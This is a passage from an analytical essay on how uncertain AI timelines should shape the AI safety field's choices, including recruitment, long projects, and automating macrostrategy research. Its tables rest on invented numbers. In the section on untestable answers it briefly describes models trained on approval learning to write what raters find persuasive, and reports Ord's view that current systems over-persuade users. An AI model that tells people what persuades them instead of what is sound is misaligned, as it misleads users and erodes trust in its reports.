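The medians don't show how uncertain the forecasters are. Kokotajlo's 80% range runs from 2027 to some time after 2050, and Ord's runs from 3 years to 100. In an interview with Robert Wiblin in July 2026, Ord said he couldn't rule out transformative AI within nine months, though he thought it unlikely. He argues that nobody should hold "short" or "long" timelines, because well-informed people disagree too much for anyone to be confident in a narrow range.

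The next table applies Ord's 2014 argument to advanced AI arriving in 2, 10 or 25 years. The results are calculated from invented assumptions: a movement grows by 20% a year, investments earn 3%, a student needs three years of training, and an experienced professional needs six months. The last row is for a strategic study that takes a year and uses 30% of the field's effort for that year, after which all the field's work is worth 10% more.

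| Use of resources now | 2 years left | 10 years left | 25 years left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hours of later work from one hour of recruitment | 1.4 | 6.2 | 95 |
| Later value of $1 invested | $1.06 | $1.34 | $2.09 |
| Years of work from a new student | 0 | 7 | 22 |
| Years of work from an experienced professional | 1.5 | 9.5 | 24.5 |
| Net gain from the study, in years of the field's work | −0.2 | 0.6 | 2.1 |

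With 25 years left, the table roughly reproduces Ord's hundredfold return on recruitment. With ten years left, recruitment is still attractive, but far less so. With two, a course for undergraduates produces no research, while a programme that helps an experienced engineer or official change jobs still produces some. Specific research becomes relatively more attractive, because there is little time left for somebody to do it better later.

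The study breaks even with four years left. It could still be worth doing with two years left if the field were growing quickly, for the same reason that a larger budget made research more worthwhile in the value-of-information example. If new donations made the field five times as large in the second year, the study would gain 0.2 instead of losing 0.2.

There is little evidence on how long community building takes to produce working researchers. Ord recalls that when he first met Dafoe, about ten years before writing the 2026 essay, he didn't know what "AI governance" meant. The field now has hundreds of practitioners. Building it took about a decade, but one person can join an existing field much faster. Even so, the preparation Muehlhauser recommended for choosing between strategic goals could take most of a decade. A funder who expects transformative AI in 2030 should therefore ask how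 soon a training programme's graduates start useful work, and judge programmes for teenagers quite differently from those for mid-career professionals.

### Covering several dates or concentrating on the early ones

Ord uses his own work as a writer of books to show how uncertainty affects slow projects. A book takes about five years to have much effect, including the time to plan, write and publish it and for people to read it. He gives transformative AI about a one in five chance of arriving within that time. If a late book is worthless, the risk of being late reduces its expected value by only about a fifth. Ord once thought there was no time for another book, but now thinks he gave that argument too much weight.

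On Kokotajlo's forecast, a five-year project started in early 2026 is slightly more likely than not to finish too late, so it keeps a little under half its expected value. To be the better choice, it would have to be more than twice as good as the best quick project, whereas on Ord's forecast it would only have to be 1.25 times as good. That gap is smaller than one might expect, given that their median forecasts are eight years apart. Ord guesses that when someone's best option takes five to ten years to pay off, it is still the best about half the time once AI timelines are taken into account, because people's best option is often several times better than their next one.

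Ord mentions another reason to favour quick work. AI safety and governance are probably more neglected now than they will be later, so direct work is worth more if done early. This advantage sometimes matters more than the risk of finishing late.

Long timelines also make nearsightedness a problem again. If transformative AI arrives in 2028, the same American president will probably be in office and the same companies will probably lead. By 2035, a crash might have ruined some of those companies, China might make its own excellent chips, and mass unemployment might have changed what voters want from AI policy. People who had warned of imminent transformation might have lost their credibility. Ord therefore wants some people to work on plans that would be hopeless today, and fewer to tailor their plans to whoever is now in charge. For instance, he told Wiblin that a European alternative to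 American AI would be pointless if only two years remained, but might be the most important project if there were ten.

He recommends that governments, universities and civil society do more to prepare for an early arrival of advanced AI. He suspects that people who already specialise in AI risk have gone beyond hedging against an early arrival and are betting on it, though he admits it's hard to know everything they are working on. He proposes that individuals specialise while the portfolio as a whole covers a wide range of arrival dates.

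#### The case for concentrating on short timelines

Critics accept that the date is uncertain but think most people should still focus on the chance that advanced AI arrives early. In that case, less will have changed, so it is easier to design work that fits the circumstances. An early arrival may be more dangerous, so there may be more risk to reduce. People also tend to think more clearly about concrete problems they expect to face soon. Work aimed at short timelines may stay largely useful if AI comes late, while a ten-year project is no help if AI comes in three years. Ord told Wiblin that short-timelines work does have special advantages, including being more concrete and more neglected.

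The extra leverage the early case needs depends on its probability. Ord gives a 20% chance of transformative AI within five years. If work aimed at one case is useless in the other, work aimed at the early case has to do four times as much good when it applies, because it applies a quarter as often (0.2 against 0.8). If it would keep half of its ordinary value after a late arrival, it has to do only twice as much good. One critic gives a 50% chance that AI will fully automate AI research within five years. With odds like those, any advantage in leverage is enough.

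Since returns diminish, even someone who accepts the critics' figures might want part of the field to work on scenarios in which AI comes later. The critics' view is also weaker for work on making surviving civilisations flourish, which is a large part of macrostrategy. This work may have more leverage if AI comes late, because institutions and values would have more time to change. One critic doubted this but considered it the best counterargument.

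Another objection to Ord is that if two or three years are too few to make AI safe, the best hedge against an early arrival may be to gain time rather than to do more technical research. On this view, much research on problems such as power grabs and digital minds implicitly assumes a long timeline, since researchers rarely explain how anyone would solve those problems in two years.

### The case for leaving hard questions until later

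Nearsightedness applies to macrostrategy too. 80,000 Hours describes an argument for putting off the field's more speculative questions. Some dangers that researchers identified long ago are starting to appear, such as sophisticated AI-enabled cyberattacks and disputes between companies and governments over who has the final say over AI. It can seem odd to study how civilisation might flourish while people are still working out how to survive these dangers. Later researchers will also know more about how AI develops, and may have AI tools that can do the hardest reasoning.

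The prospect of AI tools may give donors a good reason to wait before funding macrostrategy research. If AI one day multiplies the field's output by 100, work that would take today's field a year will take less than four days.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, by MacAskill and Moorhouse, discusses this strategy in a section on when people can and can't wait for aligned superintelligence to solve a problem. Questions that nobody needs to answer soon, such as how to compare populations of very different sizes, seem the best candidates for waiting.

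#### Getting the help sooner

Forethought's *Concrete projects to prepare for superintelligence* (2026) proposes a project to automate macrostrategy, and suggests it could make AI good at this kind of reasoning three to six months earlier than otherwise. If output were a hundred times today's, the field would do as much work in those months as it now does in 25 to 50 years. Those months might also fall during very fast AI progress, when decisions are coming quickly.

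The proposal needs several things:

- training data, and tests that measure how well AI reasons about strategy
- "scaffolds", meaning software that organises a model's work on a long task
- a replacement for journals and peer review, so that AI researchers can build on each other's findings
- people who have practised managing AI researchers
- early access to the best models, and agreements to rent computing power
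- well over $100 million to spend on running the models
- decision-makers who are willing to consider the results

A hundred million dollars is about 19 times what Forethought raised in a year, so this project would need a larger funder. But the data may be harder to get than the money. Forethought points out that there are few examples of excellent macrostrategy for a model to learn from, and that ordinary human raters may not recognise it. Oesterheld and colleagues have assembled a set of conceptual arguments rated by thoughtful people, but useful training would probably need dozens of times more ratings. Graduate students in philosophy could supply some of them. The rest would have to come from the few dozen people who already do macrostrategy, which would take time away from their own research.

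The hundredfold figure also measures output rather than insight. Ministers and company heads wouldn't read a hundred times as many reports, so somebody would still have to choose which ones they should read.

#### Answers that nobody can quickly test

*6 (Potential) Misconceptions about AI Intellectuals* is more optimistic about how hard the automation would be. It argues that AI already helps with large software projects and medical diagnosis, and that it's unclear why high-level strategy should be fundamentally harder. Good strategic thinkers owe much of their advantage to thorough analysis, which is easy to imagine AI reproducing.

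A programmer can run the code and a doctor can often see whether the patient has the disease, but macrostrategy has no such quick test. A model that learns from human approval may therefore learn to write what its raters find persuasive. Ord sees a similar fault in present systems, which he thinks try too hard to convince the user. He would prefer them to point out the greatest weakness in their own arguments.

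In *Can AI do philosophy?* (2026), the philosophy blogger Bentham's Bulldog gives perhaps a 60% chance that people could in principle build AI that discovers the right answers to important moral questions. One reason is that humans have learned things they can't verify, even though evolution selected them for reproducing and not for philosophy. The blogger rates current models as better philosophers than most undergraduates but worse than doctoral students.

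In one of the essay's schemes, philosophers grade AI systems on the quality of their reasoning, whether or not they agree with the conclusions. Developers use the grades to train a system that reasons slightly better than the philosophers. That system then grades the next one, and so on. This depends on good philosophy being easier to recognise than to produce, and progress would stop at any level where that was no longer true. Errors could also build up. If each round had a 95% chance of keeping the grading standard sound (an invented figure), ten rounds would have only about a 60% chance. And there may be no single endpoint, since an ideal follower of Kant and an ideal utilitarian might reason equally well and never agree.

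Carl Shulman has suggested another scheme, in which developers would train several superintelligent systems to reason in different ways, for example by giving more or less weight to intuition or simplicity. They would test the systems on questions with known answers in mathematics, science and forecasting, then put the untestable questions to the one that did best. But the methods that work best in physics might not work best in ethics, where a good answer may depend on starting from the right intuitions. Bentham's Bulldog suggests trusting conclusions that different systems and methods all reach. That would help less if all the systems had learned from the same human writing, because they might share its mistakes.

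Macrostrategy is easier to check than pure philosophy, since much of it concerns what AI systems, companies and governments will do. Researchers could score an AI's forecasts for the next year, or hide a serious flaw in a strategic argument and see whether the AI finds it. Passing such tests would justify some trust in the AI, though more in its forecasts than in its judgement about which future is best.

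Ord gave Wiblin another reason to expect delay. He compared a superintelligence fresh from a data centre to an outstanding graduate applying for a first job. It might be cleverer than any colleague but lack the experience a senior role requires. He guessed that gaining this experience would take six months to 20 years, depending on the job, and noted that even many copies can't experience events that haven't happened yet. Advice on how a particular government will behave in a crisis seems likely to need that sort of experience.

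### Choices that come before the help

The main reply to the case for waiting is that some decisions can't be postponed. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue, in the summary on Forethought's site, that the challenges of an intelligence explosion can't always be left to future AI systems, because developments would force important, hard-to-reverse decisions in rapid succession. 80,000 Hours adds that AI develops unevenly, so it seems unwise to count on automating macrostrategy soon.

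Some opportunities would disappear at about the time AI became able to help with them. Forethought's list of projects includes a coalition of machine learning researchers who would refuse to work for companies or governments that crossed certain lines. These researchers have influence because they are hard to replace, and they would lose most of it once AI could do their jobs. An AI system that could design the best version of this coalition could probably do those jobs too. People must also decide which AI systems to trust with strategic questions, and they can't safely leave that decision to the systems.

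Funders can take a middle course between waiting for full automation and doing everything by hand by paying for tools that are useful sooner. Forethought's *Design sketches* argues for tools that improve "strategic awareness", partly because AI progress may become too fast for people to follow unaided. These could include a public service that forecasts important events and one that works out the likely results of different policies. In a 2025 paper on such tools, Lizka Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt accept that general AI progress limits how much anyone can speed up their development, but argue that having them even slightly earlier could be decisive.

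For a particular study, then, the date of transformative AI may matter less than whether the decision it informs will come before capable AI help is available. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that the study is worth 10 units if the decision comes first and 1 unit if AI would have done the work in time anyway, and that the same money could buy a technical project worth 4. The study is the better choice if the decision has more than a one in three chance of coming first. Research on who may command the most capable AI systems probably passes that test, since companies and governments are already fighting over it. A theory of how to compare populations of different sizes probably doesn't, unless somebody is about to build such a theory into the instructions of an AI system that others will rely on.
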